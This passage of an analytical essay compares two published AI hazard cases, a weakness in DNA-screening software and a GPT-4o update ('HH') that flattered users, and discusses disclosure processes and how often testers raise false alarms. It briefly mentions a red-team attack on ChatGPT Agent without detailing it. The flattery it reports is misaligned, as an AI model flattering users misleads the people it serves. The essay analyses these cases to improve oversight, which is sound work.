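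The cases differ partly because the hazards are of different kinds. Screening software either flags a sequence or lets it through, and its makers can change it without disappointing customers. Nobody can define the right amount of warmth in a chatbot that precisely. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent was more like the DNA case, because testers could demonstrate it and OpenAI could fix the weakness within a day. A CERT process would suit that kind of weakness better than loneliness or dependence.

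Neither organisation found its hazard through a planned search of the boundaries between fields. Horvitz found the weakness in DNA screening because he needed an example for a workshop. If he had chosen another subject, it might have gone unnoticed until a researcher or a criminal came across it. Alexanian wants a standing arrangement through which AI developers can, before they publish, report such discoveries to the people who must respond. That would help only after somebody has noticed a hazard.

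Two published cases also can't show how often such hazards arise. The public knows about HH because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves, and about the DNA weakness because the team succeeded and wanted others to copy its method. A hazard that users can't see, or that a company fixes quietly, would not lead to a case report.

They are just as unhelpful for judging how often testers raise false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its post-mortem. If testers had felt uneasy about all five, their unease over HH was a weak warning, and managers who always acted on such unease would have blocked every update. If HH was the only one that troubled them, ignoring them was a much worse mistake. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often its testers objected to a launch, what the managers decided, and what happened afterwards.
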